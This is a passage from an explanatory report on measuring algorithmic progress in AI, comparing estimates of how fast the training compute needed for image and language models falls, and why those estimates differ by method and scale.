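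Their other explanation is that Hernandez and Brown retrained old networks with modern software, which may have given those networks the benefit of later improvements. This is doubtful for faster software libraries, because both studies mainly count operations, and a faster library does the same operations in less time. It is more convincing for training technique, because Hernandez and Brown believed their copy of AlexNet started from better initial parameter values than the original. That would have made the old network look more efficient and the later gains look smaller.

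The studies also used different models, as Erdil and Besiroglu excluded retrained copies and networks designed by automated search, such as EfficientNet. Without EfficientNet, the fixed-target record still shows a 25-fold gain by 2018, which is nearly the same pace. The difference in what the two methods measure probably matters more. The fixed-target record follows the network that needed the least training compute at each date to reach an accuracy that developers had long passed. The regression uses up to three of the top models from each paper, so it gives more weight to progress at the accuracies developers were aiming for.

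Chance could also explain the whole difference. As Epoch AI points out, 16 months is well inside the interval of 4 to 25 months. Hernandez and Brown gave no interval, and their six data points were too few to support a narrow one.

No newer estimate for image recognition seems to have settled the matter. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), a study of whether AI research could become self-accelerating, combines four estimates into one rate of efficiency progress. One of the four is still the nine-month figure with its interval. Researchers have mostly moved on to language models, where they use both methods. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) adapted the regression to text, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) applied the fixed-target method to recent models, with results ranging from twofold to 400-fold a year.

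## Estimates of algorithmic progress in language models

The usual reference point is an estimate that the training compute a language model needs to reach a given performance halves about every eight months. Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues estimated this in *Algorithmic progress in language models* by adapting the regression that Erdil and Besiroglu had used for image recognition. Later estimates of the yearly efficiency gain range from about 1.6-fold to 60-fold, partly because they measure different things.

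### The eight-month estimate

Ho and colleagues gathered results for more than 400 language models, mostly from about 200 papers, and ran 25 of the tests themselves. The analysis needed each model's perplexity score, publication date, number of parameters and training data size, which were available for about 230 models. The models date from 2012 to 2023. Their scores come from three long-used collections of text, two from Wikipedia and an older one called Penn Treebank. Ho and colleagues used at most three models from each paper, to keep papers with many similar models from dominating.

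They then took Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law and let parameters and data become more productive each year:

L = A / (N × e^(g_N × t))^α + B / (D × e^(g_D × t))^β

As before, L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, while t is the time in years since a reference date. The new terms, g_N and g_D, are the yearly growth rates of parameter efficiency and data efficiency. The preferred version has separate values of A and B for each collection of text. It leaves out the scaling law's constant E, because E could not be estimated precisely from the data and including it hardly changed the result.

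Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the two growth rates add up:

doubling time = ln(2) / (g_N + g_D)

In the first published fit, g_N was about 0.06 and g_D about 0.90. Their sum gives a doubling time of 8.7 months, close to the median of 8.4 months that Ho and colleagues got by refitting the equation to resampled data.

There is only weak evidence for the split these numbers imply, in which almost all the progress came from using data better. Neither yearly improvement is distinguishable from zero on its own, and when one comes out high the other comes out low, so only their combined effect is reasonably well determined. Ho later wrote for Epoch AI that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed the split. The equation also doesn't distinguish between models learning more from the same text and developers giving them better text.

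### Why there are two intervals

The preprint of March 2024 gives an interval of about 5 to 14 months around the eight-month figure. *Algorithmic progress in language models* also appeared at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, later that year, and the abstract of that version gives about 2 to 22 months. Each version in fact contains two estimates:

| Version | Preferred equation | Several equations pooled |
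|---|---|---|
| Preprint | 8.4 months (4.5 to 14.3) | 7.8 months (1.5 to 17.6) |
| NeurIPS | 6.1 months (3.3 to 11.3) | 7.5 months (1.7 to 22.5) |

The interval in the first column comes from the preprint's abstract, and the one in the second comes from the NeurIPS abstract. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 variants of their equation and ranked them by how well each predicted models left out of the fit. The narrower interval assumes the preferred equation is right and covers only the uncertainty from the limited sample of models. The wider one also covers uncertainty about which equation to use.

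Most of the apparent disagreement disappears when pooled estimates are compared with each other, because the preprint's pooled interval was already 1.5 to 17.6 months. Epoch AI attributes the later widening to updated data and also mentions a bug in the original code, which made little difference to the numbers. The preprint uses 95% confidence intervals throughout, but the NeurIPS version labels the same pooled interval 95% in one place and 90% in others.

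A forecaster doesn't know which equation is right, so the better guide is the wider interval, which runs from 1.4-fold to about 130-fold a year. Ho and colleagues doubt the fast end, and the 64-fold upper limit that Epoch AI now lists corresponds to a doubling time of exactly two months. The preferred equation's central estimate is not very stable either, and went from 2.7-fold to 3.9-fold a year between the two versions.

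### The 22,000-fold gain

Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency grew about 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023, equivalent to doubling every 7.5 months for nine years. They combine this with a roughly million-fold increase in raw training compute to get a 22-billion-fold increase in effective compute.

The total is very sensitive to the doubling time. Nine years of progress would be about 7,400-fold at a doubling time of 8.4 months and about 210,000-fold at 6.1 months. The 22,000-fold figure is a yearly rate compounded over nine years, and no comparison in the dataset shows a gain that large, or even one of 10,000-fold. Ho and colleagues point out that such a comparison would require an early model trained with a very large amount of compute, which probably doesn't exist.

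The estimated gain from the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, was 7.2-fold in the preprint and 9.6-fold in the NeurIPS version. On a logarithmic scale, that is about a fifth of all the progress since 2014, or nearly two years' worth.

As a check, they tracked the compute needed to match particular models, as Hernandez and Brown had done with AlexNet. In the preprint, the compute needed to match GPT-2 halved every 5.9 months. It halved every 6.9 months for Gopher, a larger model from 2021, and every 14.9 months for Megatron-LM, a 2019 model. The NeurIPS version drops GPT-2 and Gopher, revises the Megatron-LM figure to 11.7 months, and adds a model called ALiBi, at 16.6 months. Both of these halving times are longer than either of the NeurIPS version's regression estimates.

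Part of the measured gain may come from longer context, which lets models use more of the preceding text when they predict the next token. Ho and colleagues roughly estimate that the yearly reduction in loss from growing context lengths was 10% to 60% as large as the reduction from algorithmic progress. They attribute longer context largely to better algorithms, but it differs from learning more per calculation.

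The sizes of the models matter more for compute thresholds. About 80% of the models with known training compute used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP. Applying the eight-month figure at 10^25 FLOP extends it a thousandfold beyond most of the evidence and assumes that a gain is equally large at every scale.

### Whitfill's objection

The regression also assumes that all developers in a given year have equally good algorithms. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this is hard to believe, since it would mean a university group's algorithms are as good as those of the leading companies. If the quality of developers' algorithms affects how much compute or data they use, the regression attributes improvements to the wrong factor.

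Whitfill works through a simplified case in which data is the only input:

ln(L) = ln(B) − β × ln(D) − β_year × t − β × ε

Here ε is the unobserved amount by which a developer's algorithms are better than the average for that year. The estimated rate of progress is β_year / β.

If the developers with the most data also have the best algorithms, perhaps because the best-funded laboratories have the best researchers, loss falls faster with D than data alone would explain. The estimate of β is then too high, and the eight-month figure understates the rate of progress. The bias runs the other way if developers with better algorithms use less data, for example because a company whose model is already the best on the market has little reason to pay for a larger run. Whitfill gives arguments for both effects and doesn't claim to know which is stronger.

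The error could be large in either direction. Whitfill simulated data with a true growth rate of 45% a year, using the dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues' study. The regression estimate was only 16.5% when the correlation between data and algorithmic quality was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The exact figures depend on how much quality varies between developers, which Whitfill had to assume.

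One piece of evidence suggests that the eight-month figure overstates the rate of progress. In experiments that keep the algorithms fixed, β is about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues' regression gives about 0.04. Because the calculation of the rate divides by β, a value nine times too small would make the rate nine times too high. The comparison is rough, because the 0.37 comes from a later reanalysis of Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments, and their original value of 0.28 would make the factor seven.

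*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) describes Whitfill's correction as reducing estimated progress by about an order of magnitude. The correction applies to the growth rate, and a ninth of that rate is 13% a year, or threefold over the whole nine years. Cutting the 22,000-fold total to a tenth would instead leave 2,200-fold, or 2.4-fold a year.

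A total this small is hard to believe, given that Hernandez and Brown found a 61-fold gain in translation over three years. Whitfill calls the factor of nine a first pass and says the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues had already suggested one, which is that most of their models fall in a range of compute where it is hard to tell a steep scaling law from a shallow one. Still, Ho takes the objection seriously and calls it "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in the Epoch AI article. Whitfill's preferred remedy is experiments in which the researcher assigns both the algorithm and the amount of compute.

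### Progress measured by a capability index

Perplexity on old collections of text says little about whether a model can write software or solve a mathematics problem. Benchmarks for those skills exist, but leading models tend to master each one within a year or two, so none covers a long period. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Ho, Jean-Stanislas Denain and colleagues, gets around this by combining 38 benchmarks into one scale:

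score = σ(s × (c − d))

The function σ is the same S-shaped curve that Erdil and Besiroglu used. Each model has a capability c, and each benchmark has a difficulty d and a steepness s. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The fit uses 1,324 scores from 179 models and can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark. It estimates a capability of 1.60 for GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5. Epoch AI uses the same method, with different units, in its Epoch Capabilities Index.

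To get from capability to algorithmic progress, Ho, Denain and colleagues write capability as

c = k × ln(F) + b

where F is training compute, k is the return to more compute and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimate k from families of models that share one training recipe but differ in size, so that b is constant within each family. Three families of Meta's Llama models had enough data, and their average k was 0.168. Among models at the frontier of capability, b then rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing the second number by the first and taking the exponential gives a gain of about sixfold a year.

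Estimating k within a model family largely avoids Whitfill's problem, because the algorithms don't change as compute grows. But each family has only four models, and the estimates differ widely between families. The first two Llama generations imply fivefold and fourfold progress a year, while Llama 3.1 implies 20-fold, because its larger models gained less from their extra compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues could not explain the difference and kept all three estimates, so their range runs from no progress to 50-fold a year.

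They also tried two other ways of estimating k. Fitting a single line through every model with known compute gives a higher k and progress of only 2.7-fold a year. They expect this progress estimate to be too low, because models with more compute also tend to have better recipes, so the line's slope includes the effect of both. A regression on compute and release date together gives 20-fold a year. The same capability scores thus give 2.7-fold, sixfold or 20-fold progress a year, depending on how the analyst estimates k.

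Ho, Denain and colleagues also ran a check by direct observation, which does not require a slope. They divided the capability scale into narrow, overlapping bands. For each band, they started from the first model to reach it and looked for later models that reached it with less compute. Ten bands had enough models to fit a trend. The median reduction in compute was about tenfold a year, but individual bands ranged from twofold to 400-fold. Such trends are unreliable when they rest on a few models released close together. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating that fivefold gain to a full year gives 5^12, or about 244 million-fold.

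Distillation can also inflate the results. A developer distils a model by training it on the outputs of a larger one, and researchers usually count only the compute used to train the smaller model. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI describes, kept 97% of the performance of the language model BERT with 3% of its training compute. But DistilBERT could not have been made without BERT, so this was not a thirtyfold improvement in training a model from scratch. Ho, Denain and colleagues left out models known to be distilled, though developers don't always disclose distillation. Including the known ones changed the main estimate only from sixfold to fivefold.

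Two other studies of recent models reached rather different results. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, published *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. It uses another capability index and tracks the compute needed to match levels that earlier models had reached. This compute fell by a median of 16-fold a year across capability levels, and by about 60-fold in a weighted average with weights chosen by judgement. Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), measured capability by time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete, based on how long the task takes a person. They compared models of different sizes within two families, much as Ho and Denain did, and estimated progress of about 3.5-fold a year.

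### Training old and new recipes side by side

All these estimates rely on models that developers had already trained for their own purposes. An experiment from September 2026 came closer to what Whitfill had recommended. The researchers took one publicly documented model recipe and one public dataset for each of seven steps between 2019 and 2025, and trained models using the combinations.

The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2 and differed in architecture, optimiser, starting values and similar details. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText, which has about 9 billion tokens from web pages linked on Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, which draws on much larger web scrapes. UltraFineWeb's makers trained a classifier to select the text most likely to improve a model. Training budgets ranged from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP, and the researchers searched for the best balance of model size and data at each budget.

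They could not use loss to compare models trained on different text, so they used ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. For each newer recipe or dataset, they found the smallest compute budget that matched the score of the older one. At 10^19 FLOP, six years of better data gave a 12.0-fold gain in compute efficiency, and six years of better model recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain.

Multiplying the two gains would give about 44-fold, but the researchers measured a joint improvement of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. The gains therefore overlapped considerably when measured in compute. They looked more independent in benchmark scores, where the sum of a data effect and a model effect explained 88% of the variation between combinations.

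At Ho and colleagues' rate of about threefold a year, six years would bring a 729-fold gain, nearly 50 times as much as the experiment found. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because they cover different things:

- Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict a fixed set of texts. The experiment measured answers to benchmark questions, which reward a dataset for resembling the questions. The Pile, a collection that includes patents, court opinions and computer code, did worse than the older OpenWebText, probably for that reason.
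- Ho and colleagues' period begins in 2012 and includes the change to transformers. GPT-2, the experiment's starting point, was already a transformer.
- The experiment gave every model the same tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, and the same context length. It therefore excluded any gains from improving either, and it tested no synthetic data or newly commissioned expert writing.
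- Its largest budget was a millionth of the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold. Some techniques help mainly in large runs, while careful filtering of data may matter most for small models, which have less capacity to spare.

The reported range of 1.49-fold to 1.65-fold a year is narrow, but it covers only one standard deviation of the random variation between runs. It doesn't cover the choice of recipes and datasets, and developers' unpublished ones may have improved faster. The estimate is fairly reliable for public methods at small scale, but the rate at the frontier remains uncertain. In the experiment, data contributed more than three times as much as model recipes, so much of the "algorithmic" progress these studies measure may be better text.

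### The estimates compared

Most of the figures below leave out part of the progress in post-training, because developers publish too little about the compute it uses. They also miss engineering work. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that keeping ever faster chips busy takes a lot of work, yet a company that keeps using the same share of their peak speed appears to have made no algorithmic progress.

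Ho's own best guess, in the Epoch AI article, is tenfold a year once post-training is included, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and 50-fold. Ho adds that the guess might change from day to day. A simpler comparison in the same article implies a lower rate of two- to fivefold a year, because OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

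The table gives every rate as the factor by which the required training compute falls each year. It mixes different kinds of interval, so their widths are only roughly comparable.

| Source | Method | Period | Target | Central rate | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models*, preprint | Regression, preferred equation | 2012–2023 | Loss on three text collections | 2.7 | 1.8–6.4 (95%) |
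| *Algorithmic progress in language models*, NeurIPS | Regression, preferred equation | 2012–2023 | Same | 3.9 | 2.1–12 (90%) |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models*, NeurIPS | Regression, equations pooled | 2012–2023 | Same | 3.0 | 1.4–130 (90% or 95%) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Slope from model families | 2023–2025 | Capability index | 6 | 1–50 (range across families) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Regression on compute and date | 2023–2025 | Capability index | 20 | 7–40 (95%) |
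| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Direct observation | 2023–2025 | Bands of the index | 10 | 2–400 (range across bands) |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | Slope from model families | Recent models | Time horizon | 3.5 | 2–40 (95%, as listed by Epoch AI) |
| MIRI | Fixed targets | Recent models | Capability index | 16 (median), 60 (weighted) | 2–200 (80%, around an overall guess of 20) |
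| September 2026 experiment | Old and new recipes and data retrained | 2019–2025 | Ten benchmarks, up to 10^19 FLOP | 1.57 | 1.49–1.65 (one standard deviation) |
| Epoch AI (Ho) | Judgement, including post-training | Current rate | Overall capability | 10 | 2–50 (80%) |

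## Why the gain depends on the size of the training run

In November 2025, Gundlach and colleagues tested the assumption that algorithmic gains are equally large at every scale by trying to account for Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' 22,000-fold gain, one improvement at a time. At small scale, their experiments and other people's published results explained less than a hundredth of it. They attribute most of the rest to two changes that save more compute in larger runs. If they are right, much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady supply of new ideas came from growing training budgets.

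### Removing improvements one at a time

Gundlach and colleagues started with a transformer of only 3.6 million parameters. They replaced one modern component at a time with its older equivalent and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3. That is a perplexity of about 200, far worse than that of any useful model, but it was the lowest loss that every variant could reach.

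Most components made little difference. The largest gain, 1.87-fold, came from rescaling the numbers inside the network before each layer instead of after it. Using AdamW, the usual rule for adjusting parameters (the optimiser), instead of plain gradient descent gave a 1.67-fold gain. Rotary encoding, a newer way to represent the order of tokens, gave 1.44-fold, and better learning-rate schedules gave less than 5%. The gains reported in the papers that introduced such techniques are generally much larger.

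The gains also overlap, so removing one component at a time exaggerates what each contributed. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted four components at once, multiplying the separate gains predicted a 3.55-fold loss of efficiency, but they measured only 1.33-fold. They then compared the modern transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory), the kind of network that dominated language modelling before transformers arrived in 2017. The predicted gain was 21.7-fold, but they measured 7.9-fold. They suggest that, similarly, a Model T engine would probably run worse in a modern car than in a Model T, because the other parts don't suit it.

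Some improvements were too hard to test this way, so the researchers took rough figures from other studies: twofold for mixtures of experts, threefold for better data and 1.6-fold for better tokenizers. Multiplying these by the measured 7.9-fold gain gives a total of about 76-fold. The 22,000-fold estimate is about 290 times as large.

### Two lines with different slopes

To look for the missing factor, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of various sizes. The transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as the target loss fell. For each architecture they fitted a scaling law to the reducible loss, which is the part of the loss above the floor E:

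LSTM: L − E = a × C^(−α)

transformer: L − E = b × C^(−β)

On logarithmic axes these are straight lines, and the exponents are their slopes. Suppose an LSTM uses compute C and a transformer reaches the same loss with C′. Then b × C′^(−β) = a × C^(−α), which gives

C′ = (b/a)^(1/β) × C^(α/β)

gain = C / C′ = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β)

If the two exponents are equal, C cancels and the gain is the same at every scale, as most estimates assume. The gain grows with compute if β is larger than α and shrinks if β is smaller.

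The published fits are a = 39.7 and α = 0.067 for the LSTM, and b = 86.2 and β = 0.093 for the modern transformer. Putting these into the formula gives a gain of about 0.00024 × C^0.28. The transformer is then about seven times as efficient as an LSTM trained with 10^16 FLOP, and about 340 times as efficient as one trained with 10^22 FLOP. Each tenfold increase in compute nearly doubles the gain, although neither algorithm has changed. Below about 10^13 FLOP, where the lines cross, the LSTM would be the better choice.

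When the slopes differ, the answer also depends on which model's budget one starts from. The formula above starts from the LSTM's. Starting from the transformer's budget, and asking how much compute an LSTM would need to catch up, gives (a/b)^(1/α) × C^(β/α − 1), which is larger:

| Budget (FLOP) | Gain if the LSTM has this budget | Gain if the transformer has this budget |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 7 | 15 |
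| 10^18 | 26 | 91 |
| 10^22 | 340 | 3,200 |

With parallel lines, the last two columns would be identical.

### Reconstructing the 22,000-fold gain

The other scale-dependent change was a correction to how developers divide a compute budget between parameters and data. In 2020, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* recommended spending most of any extra compute on a larger model. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and data should grow at roughly the same rate, and trained a model called Chinchilla to demonstrate it.

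Gundlach and colleagues used Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law to calculate the gain from this correction. They found almost no gain at 10^19 FLOP, a 3.7-fold gain at 1.3 × 10^22 and a gain of about 46-fold at 10^25. The baseline for the last figure is a model with 6.4 trillion parameters trained on only 260 billion tokens, which developers would probably never have built. Part of the gain at large scale therefore comes from comparing good practice with a mistake that would have become obvious.

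They then extended their results to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a leading model's budget in 2023:

| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with the 2020 division of the budget | 352 |
| The Chinchilla correction | 3.7 |
| Everything else, including mixtures of experts | 2.6 |
| Total | about 3,360 |

On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total. The growth rate is 2.1-fold a year. The total is still a factor of 6.5 below 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better tokenizers, many small innovations or an error in their exponents could explain the gap.

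The published curves come close to this total only if 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP is the transformer's compute budget. If it is the LSTM's, they give a gain of about 230-fold for the two scale-dependent changes, instead of about 1,300-fold.

The extrapolation is also extremely long. The largest transformer in the scaling experiments had about 29 million parameters and the largest LSTM about 20 million, and the final experiments took three days on eight GPUs. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, accepts that scale dependence probably matters but objects to extending one small study across five orders of magnitude. The LSTM extrapolation is even longer. Training the largest LSTM took about 10^17 FLOP by the 6 × N × D approximation, while an LSTM matching the 2023 transformer would need more than 10^25, over 100 million times as much.

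Small errors in the slopes grow over such a distance. Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in each direction. The total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold when they held the loss at 10^16 FLOP to its measured value, and from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold when they fixed the constants a and b instead. The narrower range is the fairer test, because fixing the constants also moves the curves away from the measured losses. The statistical error in the exponents is well below 25%, but LSTMs may scale better with the kind of careful tuning that researchers have spent years giving transformers. The total has already changed once, since Gundlach and colleagues' conference abstract gives 6,930-fold.

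Earlier research on the slopes is mixed. In 2021, Droppo and Elibol found that transformers also scale better than LSTMs on speech, but in 2022, Bansal and colleagues found little difference among several translation architectures. Overall, the evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with compute is fairly good, but its size at 10^22 FLOP is highly uncertain.

### How the baseline changes the rate

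Gundlach and colleagues illustrate the problem with a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that differ only in training compute, which rises each year. The models' efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by 63% a year. Their efficiency relative to ordinary dense transformers doesn't grow, because the calculation assumes that a mixture of experts always saves a factor of two. Both results are correct, even though no new algorithms are introduced during the period.

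The assumption of a constant factor is doubtful. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) found that the advantage of mixture-of-experts models over dense models grows with compute, and predicted that it could exceed sevenfold at 10^22 FLOP. If so, progress relative to a dense transformer would not be zero either, and scale-dependent changes would account for even more of the total.

The same effect can distort a regression on historical models. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues use an equation with the same exponents for old and new architectures. Because newer models tended to be larger, the regression can attribute gains from scale to the passage of time. In a simple example from *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, developers switch from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and change nothing else until 2025, while larger budgets make the transformer's advantage ten times greater. An analyst would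 record a further tenfold gain over those seven years, or 39% a year, even though developers had adopted no new algorithm since the switch.

Estimates based on a capability index have a similar weakness. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* assumes that better algorithms raise capability by the same amount at every level of compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues acknowledge that progress might instead increase the return to compute, but leave testing this to future work.

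A forecaster can also count the same growth twice. By the fitted curves, a transformer developer whose budget grows tenfold gets ten times as much effective compute measured against transformers, but 24 times as much measured against LSTMs. The larger number is right for predicting loss with the LSTM's scaling law. Using it with a modern scaling law makes the prediction too optimistic, because that law already includes the transformer's better returns to scale.

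The difference would be largest if training budgets stopped growing. In the first version of their study, Gundlach and colleagues estimated a 21,400-fold gain for models whose compute kept rising, but only a 155-fold gain for models held at 10^18 FLOP. On a logarithmic scale, that removes about half the progress. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses these figures to estimate that the doubling time lengthens from about seven months to 13, and that most of the remaining progress comes from the switch to transformers. In the revised study, the gain at 10^16 FLOP could be as small as 20-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compare this with a 32-fold gain from a decade of Moore's law, so hardware may have improved faster than algorithms for very small models.

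Scale dependence probably doesn't explain all recent progress. Ho pointed out in early 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thought better data was the more likely reason.

### Gains at small scale

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, had already divided algorithmic advances into two groups. Compute-independent advances help about equally at every scale, while compute-dependent ones help in large training runs but do little in small ones, or even make the model worse. In their experiments, three compute-independent techniques gave a combined gain of up to 3.5-fold. The compute-dependent techniques made small models worse and had roughly no net effect as the models got larger.

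FlashAttention, one of the three helpful techniques, saves time by moving less data through memory. It doesn't reduce the number of operations, so part of the 3.5-fold gain may not be a saving in FLOP.

Sanderson and colleagues also estimated a 20- to 50-fold gain for the transformer, using translation results from the 2017 paper that introduced it. Those comparisons show a large advantage but not how it changes with scale. In a 2025 summary, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, co-author Josephson attributes perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain to compute-dependent advances. This estimate is rough because the largest model tested had about 165 million parameters and the classification of advances relied partly on earlier papers.

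Gains can also shrink with scale. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Ma, 2025) compared ten carefully tuned optimisers. The best were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW for models with 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. Muon was one of the best, and *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) also found that its advantage in pretraining loss narrows as models grow. Forethought mentions a similar finding that data filtering helped in small runs but did harm in sufficiently large ones. A test on small models can therefore overstate an improvement's value at the frontier as well as understate it.

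Muon came out of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition that provides the clearest evidence of progress at a fixed small scale. Contestants use eight H100s to train a model with about 124 million parameters to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed collection of web text as quickly as possible. Between May 2024 and March 2026 they cut the time from 45 minutes to 86 seconds, a 31-fold gain that came almost entirely from using fewer operations. Rising budgets can't explain the gain, because the target stayed the same and the compute fell.

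The yearly rate again depends on the starting point. Over the 22 months of the competition, a 31-fold gain works out to about 6.5-fold a year. But the first entry reproduced a model from 2019, and many early records came from adding known techniques. Spread over the seven years since 2019, the gain is about 1.6-fold a year, which is probably a better guide to the pace of new ideas for models of this size.

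In October 2026, *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg) reported cutting the record from 39.9 seconds to 6.7. Most of the earlier records Brunborg lists had saved less than 5%. The new method looks up short sequences of tokens and gives the model hints about what comes next. The gain is real on this task, but a large model may already have learned most of what the hints provide. Keller Jordan, who founded the competition, expects some of its other tricks won't work at larger scales.

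### What AI companies probably measure

Davidson (2026) argues in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that leading companies can avoid much of the distortion by updating their baseline often. The argument is part of a debate about whether AI systems that do AI research could improve their own algorithms ever faster on a fixed stock of chips. Critics had objected that past rates of progress overstate how fast algorithms would improve without growing compute. Davidson agrees but thinks the error is small in the companies' own figures.

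Davidson uses invented numbers to show how the gain depends on the size of the training run. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026, using better algorithms. Matching the new model with the 2025 algorithms would have taken 10^26 FLOP, so the company reports a gain of about 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of the larger budget, it could train a model with the 2026 algorithms at 10^25 FLOP. If matching that model with the 2025 algorithms would take 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, the gain at constant compute is 2.5-fold.

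The gap is modest because the company compares its new algorithms with last year's. Once a scale-dependent improvement is part of the baseline, growth in its value doesn't count as new progress. Even if the scaling slopes of the new and old algorithms differed as much as those of transformers and LSTMs, tripling the budget between measurements would inflate the measured gain by only about 50%. If the company measured every three months while its budget tripled each year, each measured gain would be about 11% too high.

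This defence applies only if companies measure progress this way, and Davidson is guessing that they do. Davidson asks them to publish how their new algorithms perform at the previous year's level of compute, which would let outsiders calculate the correction. Historical estimates that compare today's models with those of a decade ago would still be fully distorted.

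## Sudden changes in the rate, and why outsiders see them late

The loss figures that OpenAI published in November 2026 gave outsiders a rare view of progress inside a leading AI company. They showed that progress had sped up sharply about nine months earlier.

### The break in OpenAI's loss curve

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, writing for METR, a nonprofit that tests leading AI models, fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's 13 models on its sample of company code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the change and about 14% a year after it. The fit excludes an unreleased internal OpenAI model, which did even better.

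The ratio of seven is not very precise. METR's range is four to ten, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. The ratio also depends heavily on the slope before the break. If loss had been falling by 0.044 a year instead of 0.022, the ratio would be 3.5. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored similarly, although they came out almost three years apart. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model, which scored about as well as the much later GPT-5.5. Steady improvement began again with GPT-5.3.

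Some of this pattern could come from the measurement. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of code is small. Mowshowitz doubts that the whole pattern is an artefact but points out that GPT-4o splits text into tokens differently from GPT-4. If a new tokenizer makes fewer, longer tokens, each one is harder to predict, so the average loss per token rises even if the model is no worse. Without a correction, this would hide some of the progress between the two models and make the early line too flat. But the switch happened in 2024, so it can't explain why loss fell faster in 2026.

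Another objection is that developers now train their models on more code, which would exaggerate recent progress on a test made of code. But in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov found that losses on code, web text and miscellaneous text were strongly correlated across 19 models with downloadable weights, and that the choice of text hardly affected the main result. The acceleration is therefore probably real, although OpenAI's models may behave differently.

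### What a fall in loss can show

A developer can lower a model's loss with better algorithms or with more compute. OpenAI's chart plots loss against date without compute figures, so readers can't tell how much each contributed to a drop. If a company uses better algorithms to match its last model's loss with less compute, the curve stays flat even though the algorithms improved.

Even the combined effect of compute and algorithms is hard to work out from the chart. Suppose OpenAI's models followed Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, with the best division of compute between parameters and data. The reducible loss, the part above the floor E, would then be proportional to C^(−0.15), where C is effective compute. The growth in effective compute that a given fall in loss represents depends on how much reducible loss remained:

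| Reducible loss at the start of the year | Growth in effective compute if loss falls by 0.022 | Growth in effective compute if loss falls by 0.156 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.2-fold | 3-fold |
| 0.5 | 1.3-fold | 11-fold |
| 0.3 | 1.6-fold | 120-fold |

OpenAI has not published the floor for its code, so outsiders don't know which row is closest. But the middle column is low in every row compared with most estimates of algorithmic progress, which are well above 1.6-fold a year even before counting growth in compute. If the scaling law is even roughly right, the slow progress in the years before 2026 needs explaining at least as much as the fast progress in the months since.

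Loss also doesn't measure what a company gains after pretraining. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3, a later OpenAI model, had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Ivanov found a similar effect in models with downloadable weights. At a fixed loss, their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose by 6.9 points a year, about half as fast as the best such models improved overall.

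### Why loss might have fallen faster

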